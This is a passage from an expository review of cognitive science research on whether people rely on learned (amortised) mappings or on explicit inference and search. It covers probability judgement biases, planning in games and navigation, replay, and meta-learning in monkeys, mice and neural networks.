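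Suppose one learner trains only on questions with weak base rates (40% or 60%) and strong evidence (10% or 90%). The best weights are about 4.05 for the base rate and 5.49 for the evidence, which answer every training question exactly right. Another learner trains on strong base rates and weak evidence, and learns the same two weights, swapped. Both learners then answer both kinds of question.

| Question | Exact answer | Learner used to strong evidence | Learner used to strong base rates |
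|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 90%, evidence 40% | 85.7% | 74.5% | 85.7% |
| Base rate 40%, evidence 90% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 74.5% |

The learner trained on strong evidence neglects a strong base rate, while the one trained on strong base rates gives strong evidence too little weight. Both make these mistakes on questions absent from their training, much as the insect learner did when it used one weight for every sample size. The answers in the two rows are equally hard to compute.

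Binz and colleagues report that Dasgupta and colleagues trained a neural network on many probability problems and limited its hidden units. With one hidden unit, the network reproduced many human biases, including both base-rate neglect and conservatism. Binz and colleagues add that no one has found a traditional Bayesian model that captures all of these findings.

Reproducing both errors is an achievement for such a small network, but it is only moderate evidence about people. Researchers have to choose the network's training questions without a complete record of the probability questions that people meet in daily life. The theory can therefore explain either error by assuming suitable experience, so testing it requires an experiment that controls people's experience.

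### Changing what people practise

Dasgupta and colleagues ran such a test, which Gershman summarises. One group practised on questions in which the evidence was highly informative and the base rates were not. They learned in effect to ignore the base rates, and made errors on later test questions with informative base rates. Another group practised on questions with informative base rates and weak evidence, and made errors when the evidence was strong. The two groups gave different answers to the same test questions.

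This is the most direct evidence so far for the stronger version of the claim about people. The groups differed only in the questions they had practised, so a fixed method of inference, however approximate, cannot explain why their answers differed. Stored answers do not easily explain the difference either, because the errors appeared on types of test questions that had been rare during practice.

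But the mapping is very simple, with only two sources of information to combine. Participants might have noticed that one source was usually uninformative and stopped paying attention to it. This would also count as learning from the distribution of questions, but it is much simpler than the mappings that would explain fast causal reasoning or planning. Participants also practised within the experiment, whereas the theory is supposed to explain habits that people bring with them.

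In a 2017 study, Andrew Cohen and colleagues asked people to judge the probability of a medical condition after a test result. People's answers were further from Bayes' rule when the stated numbers were hard to believe, such as a false-positive rate of 80% or a 50% base rate for pneumonia. Bayes' rule works the same way for any numbers, so a person who simply applied it would be unaffected by how believable they were. Gershman regards the effect as a natural consequence of amortised inference, because a network with limited capacity uses it mostly for common situations.

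A simpler explanation, though, is that people who don't believe that half the population has pneumonia may substitute a more plausible figure and then reason quite well from it. To rule this out, an experimenter could ask participants to repeat the numbers they used, or make a strange combination believable by letting people observe it.

Soltani, Khorsand and colleagues (2016), in *Neural substrates of cognitive biases during probabilistic inference*, provide some support from a different kind of task, in which people learned what various cues predicted while earning rewards. They conclude from their experiments and a model of changing synapses that people estimated the posterior directly rather than combining a prior with a likelihood. A recognition model would provide such a direct link from cues to answers. Such a link also explains why people might find it hard to adjust when only the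 base rate changes, since they would have no separate base rate to update.

### Heuristics from a limit on storage

The number of hidden units limits the memory a network uses while it runs. One can also limit the memory needed to store the network. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, trained networks with a penalty on description length, the number of bits needed to record their weights. They wanted to know whether this would produce the heuristics, or simple rules, that psychologists had already proposed for human decisions.

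Each problem was a series of ten choices between two options with four numerical attributes. The network had to work out from feedback how much each attribute mattered, and then start again with a new set of weights. Its training minimised

average prediction loss + penalty × description length

With a large enough penalty, the network's strategy depended on the information available beforehand. If the attributes always appeared in order of importance, it learned to use only the first one. If higher values were always better, it learned to add up the four attributes with equal weight. With neither kind of information, it learned to give each attribute its own weight. Networks without the penalty showed only a tendency towards the first two rules, mostly in the early choices, so the information alone did not produce the heuristics.

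Binz and colleagues then gave students the same kinds of problem, framed as contests between aliens. Each student made ten choices in each of 30 contests.

| Clue | Predicted strategy | People it described best |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes in order of importance | Use only the most important | 23 of 28 |
| Higher values are better | Add all attributes equally | 24 of 24 |
| None | Weight each attribute separately | 22 of 27 |

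The last experiment used two attributes instead of four, because many people performed close to chance with four. In that experiment, the limited network fitted the 22 people's choices better than an "ideal observer" did, though the ideal observer also weighted the attributes separately. In all three experiments, people whose choices suggested a stronger limit on description length tended to decide faster.

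A single principle thus predicted when people would use each rule. This is a considerable success, because earlier studies had disagreed about whether people use these rules at all. However, the comparison with the ideal observer slightly favours the network, which trained with the clues about order and direction that the ideal observer ignored.

The experiments are also much better evidence for limited capacity than for prior training. Participants improved during each contest but not from one contest to the next, and Binz and colleagues did not vary what people had practised beforehand. Someone told that higher values are always better could decide on the spot to add them up. Here too, Binz and colleagues use meta-learning only as a tool for building models.

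### The Bayesian sampler

Other theories explain systematic errors without any learned mapping. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) suggest that people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases. Someone at a village fair, for example, might imagine throwing balls at a coconut and count the hits. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that more than 25,000 cases are needed to be practically certain of a probability to within 0.02. People presumably imagine far fewer, so the raw proportion of hits is often extreme, such as 100% after a single imagined throw that hits.

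A sensible person would allow for this by combining the sample with a prior. If S of N imagined throws hit, the estimate is

(S + c) / (N + 2c)

where c acts like a number of extra cases added to each side. With c = 1, a single imagined hit gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of certainty. If the true probability is 90% and the person imagines ten throws, the average estimate is (9 + 1)/12, or 83%. Estimates of rare events rise in the same way, so people avoid the extremes. Zhu and colleagues also call this conservatism, although they apply the word mainly to simple estimates and not to the way people combine a prior with new evidence.

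The correction also makes judgements inconsistent. Suppose a person imagines one throw, which hits the coconut and knocks it off. With c = 1, the estimated probability is 2/3 for a hit, 2/3 for a hit that knocks it off, and 1/3 for a hit that does not. The last two should add up to 2/3, the probability of a hit, but they add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues argue that greater accuracy is worth this inconsistency, since people who imagine new cases for each question would be inconsistent anyway.

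In two new experiments, their model predicted people's average judgements better than an earlier theory that attributes the errors to noise. Its advantage came from conditional probabilities, such as the chance of knocking the coconut off *if* the ball hits it. For the spread of an individual's answers, the better model depended on how many samples the researchers assumed.

The sampler does not explain the 80% answer to the taxi problem as easily. If people sample from the correct posterior, the correction moves their average estimate from 41% towards 50%, but never past 50%. To reach 80%, people must also make some other mistake, such as leaving the base rate out of the cases they imagine.

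### Beliefs that are costly to hold

Another possibility is that the brain could calculate the right posterior but settles for one that is cheaper to represent. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021), in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, work this out for someone who watches a coin and estimates how often it lands heads. After each toss, the person chooses the belief that minimises

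distance from the Bayesian belief + λ × cost of the belief

where λ sets how much the cost matters. The distance is the KL divergence, and Prat-Carrabin and colleagues try two kinds of cost.

If precise beliefs take effort, the best compromise is to flatten the Bayesian belief by raising it to the power 1/(1 + λ). The person repeats this after every toss, so the influence of each toss fades as new ones arrive. With λ = 1, the latest toss counts twice as much as the previous one and four times as much as the one before that. Even after a very long run of heads, the estimated probability of heads only approaches 2/3, and a single tail brings it back to about 1/2.

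In the long run, the average estimate for a coin with a probability p of heads is

(p/λ + 1) / (1/λ + 2)

This is the Bayesian sampler's formula with N = 1/λ and c = 1. If λ is 0.1 and the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the average estimate is 83%, the same as for someone who imagines ten cases. The two theories assume different mental processes, but average estimates alone cannot distinguish them.

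The other penalty applies to beliefs that make the world seem unpredictable. It has the opposite effect, because a coin that favours one side is easier to predict than a fair one. With λ = 0.5, a person would come to believe that a coin that lands heads 60% of the time lands heads about 68% of the time. If λ is above 1, the person never accepts that a fair coin is fair. They switch occasionally between believing that it favours heads and believing that it favours tails, and whichever belief they hold longer takes up about 82% of the experiment on average, however long the experiment lasts.

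So a theory without learned mappings can also produce errors in both directions, but it has to assume a different cost for each. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues present a mathematical framework. They do not set out to predict when people will overweight a base rate and when they will overweight evidence, and they explicitly do not claim that the framework fits human data better than other models.

Memory limits could cause further errors. *Human learning of probability distributions is biased toward moderate structural complexity* reports eight experiments on learning distributions in which people saw too many clusters in data that had only one and too few in data that had many. A network trained mostly on moderately complex data might make the same mistakes. In the best-fitting model, however, they come from approximate Bayesian inference that becomes less likely to add a cluster as the number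 of clusters grows.

### The history of questions

Several theories can predict similar errors, so to tell them apart, researchers need to change something that matters in only one of them. The clearest candidate is the set of questions people have answered before.

| What the experimenter changes | Limited recognition model | Bayesian sampler | Cost of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions, with the same test question | Different errors | Same average answer | Same answer |
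| Order of the observations within a question | No effect, unless training makes order matter | Same average answer | Recent observations count more |
| Time allowed for an answer | Little effect on a single pass | Less bias with more samples | No effect, unless precision becomes cheaper |

Zhu and colleagues assume that people generate new examples every time they answer a question, so the basic form of their theory predicts that practice on unrelated problems will not change the average answer. In Prat-Carrabin and colleagues' theory, the answer depends on the tosses of the current coin and not on earlier coins. Both theories need an addition to explain why Dasgupta and colleagues' two groups answered the same questions differently.

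The first row of the table is easy to confuse with the second. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, point out that base-rate neglect should make the order of evidence matter. Suppose someone draws beads from an urn, and each red bead adds 1 to the log odds while each blue bead subtracts 1. If they keep only 80% of their previous belief at each step, they end at −0.65 after two reds then two blues, and at +0.65 after two blues then two reds. The correct total is zero in both cases. Their answer depends on the history of *observations*, but they apply the same rule to every urn, so this dependence is not evidence of amortisation.

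Some rival theories do predict that earlier questions affect later answers. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* proposes that people track how reliable different sources of information have been, and adjust the weights on priors and evidence after prediction errors. *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* similarly attributes conservatism and base-rate neglect to weights that vary with context. Someone who practised with uninformative base rates would learn to give base rates less weight in general, and would then make the same kind of error as the participants in Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment. German and colleagues' runtime learning could also produce such effects if people recall the practice questions as examples.

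People's answers to the questions they have practised most could help to show whether they use adjustable weights or a recognition model. The single-unit learner trained on strong evidence was exactly right about weak base rates, because it had trained on them, and went wrong only when a base rate was strong. Someone who had halved the weight on all base rates would be wrong about weak ones too. With a base rate of 60% and evidence of 10%, the single-unit learner gives the correct answer of 14.3%, while the person with the halved weight would say 12.0%. An experiment would need many trials to detect such a small difference.

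Practice also cannot explain everything people do well. In three experiments, *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) compared people with a program that builds a probabilistic model from a description of a situation and applies Bayesian inference to it. The program's judgements generally agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. The program often reproduced how widely people's answers varied.

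This result favours the view that people can build a model when they need one, as Ong and colleagues argued in their reply to Binz and colleagues. But a person with a sufficiently general learned mapping could give the same answers, so agreement with a Bayesian program does not show that people reason as the program does. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups different practice before they read the same new description. People's errors should depend on which practice they had if they rely on a learned mapping, but the practice should make little difference to their answers if they build a model and work out its consequences from scratch.

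## Evidence from human planning: practice, search and rehearsal

People get better at planning with practice, and there are two broad explanations. Practice might replace search with learned responses, so an expert sees the right move without working it out. Or it might improve the search itself, so an expert looks further ahead and wastes less time on bad moves. If the first explanation is right, experts should search less than novices. If the second is right, they should look at least as far ahead.

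### The case for learned responses

In a 2024 commentary on Binz and colleagues' article, Jacques Pesnot-Lerousseau and Christopher Summerfield argued that much of the behaviour psychologists count as planning may come from meta-learned responses, though they accept that people sometimes plan explicitly, especially when the stakes are high. Part of their evidence comes from AI, where one trained network can make choices that look like planning in the two-step task and another can play strong chess without a search program. These examples show that good choices don't prove that someone searched. They are weaker evidence that people don't search, particularly since Leela's chess network was found to look ahead within a single pass.

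Their other argument is that search alone can't explain why people keep improving with practice. Someone who knows the rules of chess already has a complete model of what every move does. If skill came only from searching with that model, players should stop improving once they had mastered the rules, yet Magnus Carlsen kept improving after his first game at age five. Pesnot-Lerousseau and Summerfield anticipate the reply that people also get better at searching, and object that it doesn't explain *why* search should deepen with practice.

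### Planning depth in a board game

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, measured whether people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. They used a variant of tic-tac-toe in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, so nobody can search them all.

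Planning is invisible, so they fitted a model to each person's moves. To choose a move, the model works as follows:

1. It scores a position by counting patterns, such as unfinished rows, and giving each kind a weight. It overlooks some patterns at random, to imitate lapses of attention.
2. It extends the line of play that currently looks best for both players, scores the new positions and updates the earlier scores.
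3. It discards moves with low scores, repeats step 2 for a while, and then plays the best move it has found.

The fitted model predicted 41% of people's moves in games not used to fit it, far more than picking an empty square at random would. It also partly predicted how long people thought (a correlation of 0.35) and, in ten people, which squares they looked at (0.54).

In the main experiment, 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their ratings rose by about 90 points, enough to score 63% against their earlier selves. Planning depth, the length of the best line in the fitted model's search, rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in total. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The weights people gave to the patterns did not improve. Participants played faster in the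 later sessions, so longer thinking time does not explain the deeper search.

Planning depth also rose among 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a phone app. Their weights did improve, but had started out worse than the laboratory participants' weights.

So practice seems to have increased search in this game, whereas it reduced the number of rollouts in Jensen and colleagues' simulated planner. But when another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time searched deeper without playing any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of deeper search.

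### Learning that makes search cheaper

Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts may look further ahead because they more quickly recognise the patterns that the model uses to score positions, and so can evaluate more positions per second. In a memory test, better players were better at reconstructing these patterns.

Learning which moves to ignore would help even more. Suppose a player has time to evaluate 64 final positions. If four moves seem worth considering at every turn, the player can look three moves ahead, because 4³ = 64. Evaluating positions twice as fast would let the player look only half a move further. But learning to consider just two moves at every turn would let the player look six moves ahead, because 2⁶ = 64.

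This answers Pesnot-Lerousseau and Summerfield's objection but concedes part of their case. Search deepens because it relies on evaluations that people learn, much as AlphaZero's search relies on its network. Van Opheusden and colleagues did not study how players learn, but they name AlphaZero as a promising model of that process.

Learned patterns could also make experts appear to search more deeply than they do. Suppose a player has two unfinished rows and the opponent can block only one of them. A novice has to work out that this wins, while an expert may recognise it on sight. If the model's list of patterns doesn't include this one, the model can reproduce the expert's choice only by searching further, so its estimate of the expert's depth will be too high. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that depth increased with expertise in all the versions of the model they tried, but they concede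 that they cannot rule out patterns missing from every version.

Chess researchers have argued over whether stronger players search better or recognise more patterns since 1946, when Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud. He found no difference between stronger and weaker players' search, but the stronger ones were better at reconstructing positions from memory. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the later evidence, which is mixed. In some experiments, time pressure and counting backwards, which should disrupt search more than pattern recognition, hurt experts more than novices. Other experiments found no difference in search. One compromise is that better search explains how novices become experts, while pattern recognition explains the later progress to grandmaster.

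Kuperwajs and colleagues describe tree search as the dominant framework for modelling human planning, though no model yet describes the steps people go through when they plan in chess. They also describe "plan-until-habit" models, in which a person searches a few steps ahead and relies on stored values beyond that. These models reproduce the effect of time pressure on planning depth and the gradual shift from planning to habit with practice.

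People still plan after long experience. Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and Brunec (2025), in *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning*, studied London taxi drivers planning routes street by street. The drivers work out a route for each journey and settle some of its decisions early, giving priority to the complex parts. Collins and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, report that people who are new to a game also simulate, quickly but not deeply.

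### Habits and stored predictions

People can also store part of a plan. The simplest case is a habit, a stored link from a situation to an action. Suppose somebody leaves home every morning and turns right to catch a bus to a café, when they could turn left to catch one to a bakery. If they turn right out of habit, they will keep doing so for a while after the café gets worse, because the habit contains no information about where the bus goes or what the café is like.

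The successor representation stores more. For each choice, it records which situations usually follow, but not how good they are. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) gives the definition in two parts. M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to situation s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. The value of s is then

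V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward in s′ and the sum covers all situations. Following the consequences of an action is the expensive part of planning, and M stores the result. Only multiplication and addition remain for run time.

If each step into the future reduces a visit's weight by 10%, turning right has stored weights of 1 for the first bus and 0.9 for the café. Turning left has weights of 1 for the second bus and 0.9 for the bakery. With a reward of 5 for the café, 3 for the bakery and nothing for the buses, turning right is worth 4.5 and turning left 2.7. If the café's reward drops to 1, turning right is worth 0.9, so the person immediately turns left.

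Suppose the café is still good, but the person finds out at the two bus stops that the buses have swapped destinations. Someone who searches can combine this with what they know about the way to each stop and turns left, while someone who relies on the successor representation still turns right, because the stored weights for turning right still include the café.

| What the person learns | Habit | Successor representation | Search |
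|---|---|---|---|
| The café has got worse | Turns right | Turns left | Turns left |
| The buses have swapped destinations | Turns right | Turns right | Turns left |

Psychologists test people in the same way. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version in which people first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped, before choosing between the two starting pictures. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences, which suggests that they rely partly on stored predictions.

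A planner who is slow to revise beliefs about sequences could produce the same difference. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) simulates a planner who, after each observation, corrects 90% of an error about rewards but only 30% of an error about what follows what. After seeing the swapped bus once, this planner would still give the old destination a probability of 0.7 and turn right. After a second sighting, the probability would fall to 0.49 and the planner would turn left. Researchers can therefore separate the two explanations better by varying how often people see the change.

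### Replay between tasks

The person with the outdated weights could correct them before the next morning just by recalling that turning right leads to the first bus and connecting this with the bus's new destination. The reinforcement-learning algorithm Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, does this systematically. Between decisions, it replays or simulates experiences and learns from them as if they had just happened.

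Rats may do something similar. Their hippocampus, a brain area important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which is active when the rat is in particular locations. As *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* explains, these cells also become active in sequences during rest and sleep. The sequence can match a route the rat recently took, which is called replay, or one it might take later, which is called preplay.

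Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, looked for replay in 24 people playing thieves. Each player began in a starting room and learned which of two other rooms to enter to steal the most money. The experimenters then changed the amounts and let the players revisit only the two later rooms, with three 30-second rests. The starting room had a picture of a face and the later rooms had pictures of scenes, or the reverse, so a brain scan could show whether a resting player was thinking about the starting room.

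When the changes called for a new first choice, people who showed more replay of the starting room were more likely to switch to it (a correlation of 0.54). When no switch was needed, there was no reliable correlation. These results fit Dyna well, but the scan could identify only the type of picture, and people who are good at replanning might also replay more for some other reason.

In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues (2020) studied 40 people using magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields many times a second, and found a different pattern. People who adapted flexibly from one trial to the next replayed their moves mostly during the task, after surprising results, while less flexible people replayed them during rests. Eldar and colleagues suggest that replay at rest builds a stored policy, which can adjust to a change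 over several minutes, as in the thieves' game, but is too rigid for a task that changes from trial to trial.

Resting does not always help, either. *Children leverage predictive representations* (2026) reports that an opportunity to replan during rest made no difference to behaviour at any age tested. Replay probably also has uses besides planning. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After learning the result, they replayed paths they had visited less often recently, which looks more like preserving memories than planning.

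### Solving tomorrow's problem today

Dyna normally practises for one goal. In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) propose that people also practise for goals they haven't pursued yet, through a process called Multitask Preplay. For example, someone looking for coffee in a new neighbourhood passes near a grocery shop. Later they recall the walk, imagine turning off their route to reach the shop, and learn from the imagined trip.

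In their algorithm, a network estimates Q(s, a, g), the future reward from taking action a in situation s when the goal is g. Training on real and imagined steps reduces the squared error

[r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g)]²

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the person eventually needs groceries, the network can supply each action without a search. This is amortised planning, with imagined errands as the training problems.

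The theory predicts that people will reuse familiar routes for new goals, even when a better one exists, and will start faster from places where they could have rehearsed. Carvalho and colleagues tested this on grids with about 100 people per experiment. In one experiment, people practised fetching certain objects and then had to fetch a new one nearby. A shortcut had opened, so the best new route took 55 steps and the best route along a familiar path took 61.

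| Player | How often it reused the familiar path |
|---|---|
| People | 62.8% |
| Multitask Preplay | 99.5% |
| Depth-first search (follows one route to its end before trying another) | 39.0% |
| Breadth-first search (finds the shortest route) | 0% |

Methods that stored predictions without imagining new trips rarely reached the object. People's figure is closer to depth-first search's 39% than to preplay's 99.5%, though Carvalho and colleagues see the result as support for preplay. People who used preplay on about two fifths of trials and depth-first search on the rest would produce the same figure, so a mixture fits the data at least as well as preplay alone.

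Response times provide separate evidence. In three further experiments, people started either where a familiar path came close to the new object or in an unfamiliar part of the map, with routes of equal length. They took about 12% to 19% longer to make their first move from the unfamiliar places. The advantage of the familiar places was no smaller when people had not known during practice which object they would have to fetch. In another experiment, people made their first move about 6% faster from a familiar place even though the route from there was longer, at 56 steps instead of 44.

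Search should take longer for longer routes, so search alone doesn't easily explain this last result. But people may also respond faster in a familiar place because they need less time to work out where they are. A better control would compare two equally familiar places, where people had a chance to rehearse the new goal in only one of them.

Carvalho and colleagues repeated the first test in a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, where people could see only their immediate surroundings during the test. They reused practised paths about 67% of the time, whether or not they knew the future goal in advance. After training on up to 512 Minecraft worlds, artificial agents that used preplay did better in 10,000 new worlds than agents trained by Dyna or by model-free methods. Their advantage depended on tasks occurring together in predictable combinations, and they imagined trips using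 a perfect model of the world, which people do not have.

### Telling a fast response from a fast search

Most of these tasks record a choice, but a stored response and a quick search can produce the same choice. In the two-step task, a habit can look like planning, and people who plan with wrong assumptions about the task can appear to be acting from habit, as Kuperwajs and colleagues note.

A fast answer does not rule out planning. Recordings of human brain activity suggest that people can step through a simulated sequence at 40 to 200 milliseconds per step, or 5 to 25 steps a second, so a person who answers within a second could have searched several steps ahead. Kuperwajs and colleagues also describe a slower process of about 800 milliseconds per step, which probably corresponds better to conscious planning. It is unclear whether the two processes serve different functions. People might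 also finish planning before it is time to answer. In Eldar and colleagues' task, the more flexible people made their second moves faster, and their brain activity revealed the second move before they had seen the result of the first.

Changes in response time are more useful than response times alone. If people search, they should take longer when they have to consider more steps or options, whereas a single pass through a learned mapping should take about the same time. Eye movements can also show the order in which people consider the options. In *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation*, people's gaze moved rapidly along the path they were about to take. Neural recordings can show this order when there is nothing to look at, though neither method proves that the simulated steps caused the choice.

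Changing the rules after practice is probably the strongest test, provided the change is unlike any the person has met before, because a meta-learned network can adapt to familiar kinds of change without searching. For example, an experimenter could train people on four-in-a-row and then announce that only diagonal rows count. People who relied on stored responses would keep building horizontal rows and lose most of their advantage over novices. People who had become better at searching in general would adapt at once and look as far ahead as before. If learned patterns make deep search feasible, practised players should still search under the new rule, but less deeply until they have learned which patterns now matter.

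## Where people could have got the training: learning, development and evolution

People can practise a board game in a laboratory, but hardly anyone deliberately practises judging the length of an unfamiliar insect. If people answer such questions quickly because of earlier training, that training must have come from ordinary life or from evolution. To judge whether ordinary life is enough, we can compare the number of problems an artificial network is trained on with the number a child could meet.

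### Counting the practice problems

In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to sort things into two categories. In one problem, the network receives the sodium, fat and protein content of one food at a time, predicts whether the food is healthy, and is then shown the correct answer. They had about 10,000 different three-feature problems, each with about 100 examples. Training ran for 500,000 episodes, each using a batch of problems.

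The total depends heavily on the batch size. A follow-up paper, *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025), used 64 problems per batch for a related task, so the table includes batch sizes of both 64 and one, the lowest possible. Its figures are based on 14 waking hours a day, or about 92,000 before the age of 18.

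| What counts as practice | Problems | Problems per day | Examples with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each different problem, once | 10,000 | 1.5 | 11 per waking hour |
| Every episode, one problem each | 500,000 | 76 | 9 per waking minute |
| Every episode, 64 problems each | 32 million | 4,900 | 10 per waking second |

A child might manage the first row, but not the last. The two rows differ only because the network is trained on each problem repeatedly, about 3,200 times with batches of 64. Replay during rest could give a brain some of this repetition without new experience, though nobody knows how much.

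The count is uncertain for other reasons too. The network might have learned almost as well from fewer than 500,000 episodes, but those episodes taught it only one narrow skill, and a child has to learn many skills in the same 18 years. The maze planner that Jensen and colleagues built practised for eight million episodes of 20 seconds each, which would take a person almost nine years of waking life.

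People may also get practice without a teacher. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) points out that language models are trained only to predict the next word, yet develop methods for tasks as different as modular arithmetic and word problems. A child who always predicts what will happen next would get feedback all day, and what they learned might carry over to other tasks. But a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, and Meta trained its small Llama 3 model on more than 100,000 times as much text. So if people learn this way, they must learn much more from each example than current networks do, or start from something much better than random weights.

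### Monkeys that learned how to learn

Animals can get better at learning within one lifetime. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow published experiments in which monkeys chose between two objects, one of which had food under it. Within each problem, the food stayed with the same object while the objects' positions varied. The next problem used two new objects.

Harlow gave each of eight monkeys 344 of these problems: 32 with 50 trials each, 200 with six, and 112 with about nine. Each monkey therefore did roughly 3,800 trials. On the first few problems, their second choice was barely better than chance, but by the last few dozen it was right more than 95% of the time. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) describes the ideal policy as guessing on the first trial and letting its outcome decide all the later choices.

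Someone who knew how the problems work and applied Bayes' rule would do the same. Each object starts with a 50% chance of hiding the food, and looking under either one raises the chance to 100% for the object that hides it. The monkeys slowly learned this over hundreds of problems (the outer loop), then used it to solve each new problem after one trial (the inner loop). Harlow called the result a learning set. Binz and colleagues note that researchers have since found similar effects in many species, including humans.

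The monkeys needed fewer than one problem for every thousand episodes the network had. But their task was much easier, because a simple rule solves it, which is to choose the same object again if it had food and otherwise switch. Learning sets are therefore good evidence that a few hundred problems can teach an animal a simple way of learning, but weak evidence that ordinary experience can teach the complicated mappings that fast causal reasoning or planning would need.

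### Dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

In 2018 Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed a theory of how the brain carries out both loops. Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. On the usual view, this signal strengthens the connections behind successful choices, and that is how the animal learns which choice to make. Wang and colleagues gave dopamine a slower job:

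1. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the areas connected to it work as a recurrent network that receives information about what the animal sees, what it did and what reward it got.
2. Over many tasks, dopamine gradually changes the connections in this network.
3. Eventually the network's activity can keep track of a new task by itself. The animal then adapts within a few trials, without waiting for its connections to change.

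They tested the theory by training artificial networks and then holding their weights fixed. One network, which took images as input, learned to solve new versions of Harlow's problem after a single trial.

Another simulation addressed a puzzling finding about dopamine. In 2010, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues studied monkeys in a task with two targets whose values could swap. Once a monkey found out that one target's value had changed, its dopamine neurons also responded differently to the other target, which it had not tried since the swap. A learner that updates only the value of the option it has just tried would not show this pattern. Binz and colleagues report that a network trained on the same task did show it, presumably because it had learned in training that the two values change together. A further simulation imitated experiments in which researchers blocked or boosted dopamine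 signals while rats chose between two options.

In 2023, Ryoma Hattori, Takaki Komiyama and colleagues tested the theory more directly by training mice on a task in which the better of two options kept changing. Over many sessions, the mice became better at adjusting from trial to trial. Blocking changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, reduced this improvement. Expert mice could still learn within a session under the same block, but silencing the area's activity impaired them. The theory predicts this pattern, and these results are the best evidence so far that a real brain separates the two loops. However, they come from a single simple task and do not establish that dopamine supplied the training signal.

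In an older theory, which Kenji Doya set out in 2002, dopamine and similar chemicals have the simpler role of adjusting a few settings of a fixed learning method, such as how strongly each outcome changes the animal's estimates. This could explain how Harlow's monkeys solved each problem after one trial, because one trial is enough if a single outcome completely decides an animal's estimate. It doesn't explain as easily why dopamine neurons respond to a change in an option the monkey has not tried.

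In *The reinforcement metalearner as a biologically plausible meta-learning framework* (2024), Vriens, Horan and colleagues object that networks like those in Binz and colleagues' article are hard to interpret and hard to prove wrong, which limits their use in neuroscience. Binz and colleagues reply that researchers adjust the networks' many weights to do well at a task, not to fit human data, so any one network can fail to match people or brains. They admit that the framework as a whole is harder to refute. This matters here because a researcher whose network fails can always try different training problems.

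### Changed surroundings or changed capacity

If experience trains people's methods of learning, children and adults should learn differently, and they do. In games where players choose between options to earn rewards, children vary their choices more than adults do. Children usually earn less but learn more about how the game works.

Nussenbaum and Hartley (2024), in *Meta-learned models as tools to test theories of cognitive development*, distinguish two explanations for differences between children and adults. Children may have adapted to different surroundings, in which rewards are less predictable and there is more time to benefit from exploring. Or they may have less mental capacity, and so make worse use of the same kind of experience. The two are hard to separate in children, but researchers can vary a network's training problems and its capacity independently.

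In 2022, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz varied both a network's training and the complexity of the methods it could use. When they made rewards more variable during training, the network later explored more like human participants, which suggests that people expect a noisier world than the one in the experiment. When they let the network use more complex methods, its tendency to seek out unfamiliar options changed in much the same way as people's does during adolescence. So differences in training and in the complexity of methods can each explain some of the findings.

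Capacity can also be limited in more than one way. Children often know a rule before they can act on it. Nussenbaum and Hartley suggest that knowing the rule may depend on the brain's wiring, which corresponds to a network's weights, while using it depends on working memory and control, which correspond to the network's activity. They also doubt that surroundings and capacity are separate, because meeting more varied problems may make more complex learning possible.

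None of this shows how much suitable practice children get. *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges* (2024) points out that meta-learning's value for explaining development depends on how common it is in natural environments, which researchers still have to measure.

### What ancestors could pass on

Wang describes learning as happening on nested timescales. Evolution supplies knowledge of what holds almost everywhere, such as how objects move, so a child does not start from random weights. Within a lifetime, people learn general skills, such as navigating a city, that help with specific tasks, such as finding a restaurant in a new city. Similarly, animals are born with a tendency to form place cells but have to learn the layout of each place.

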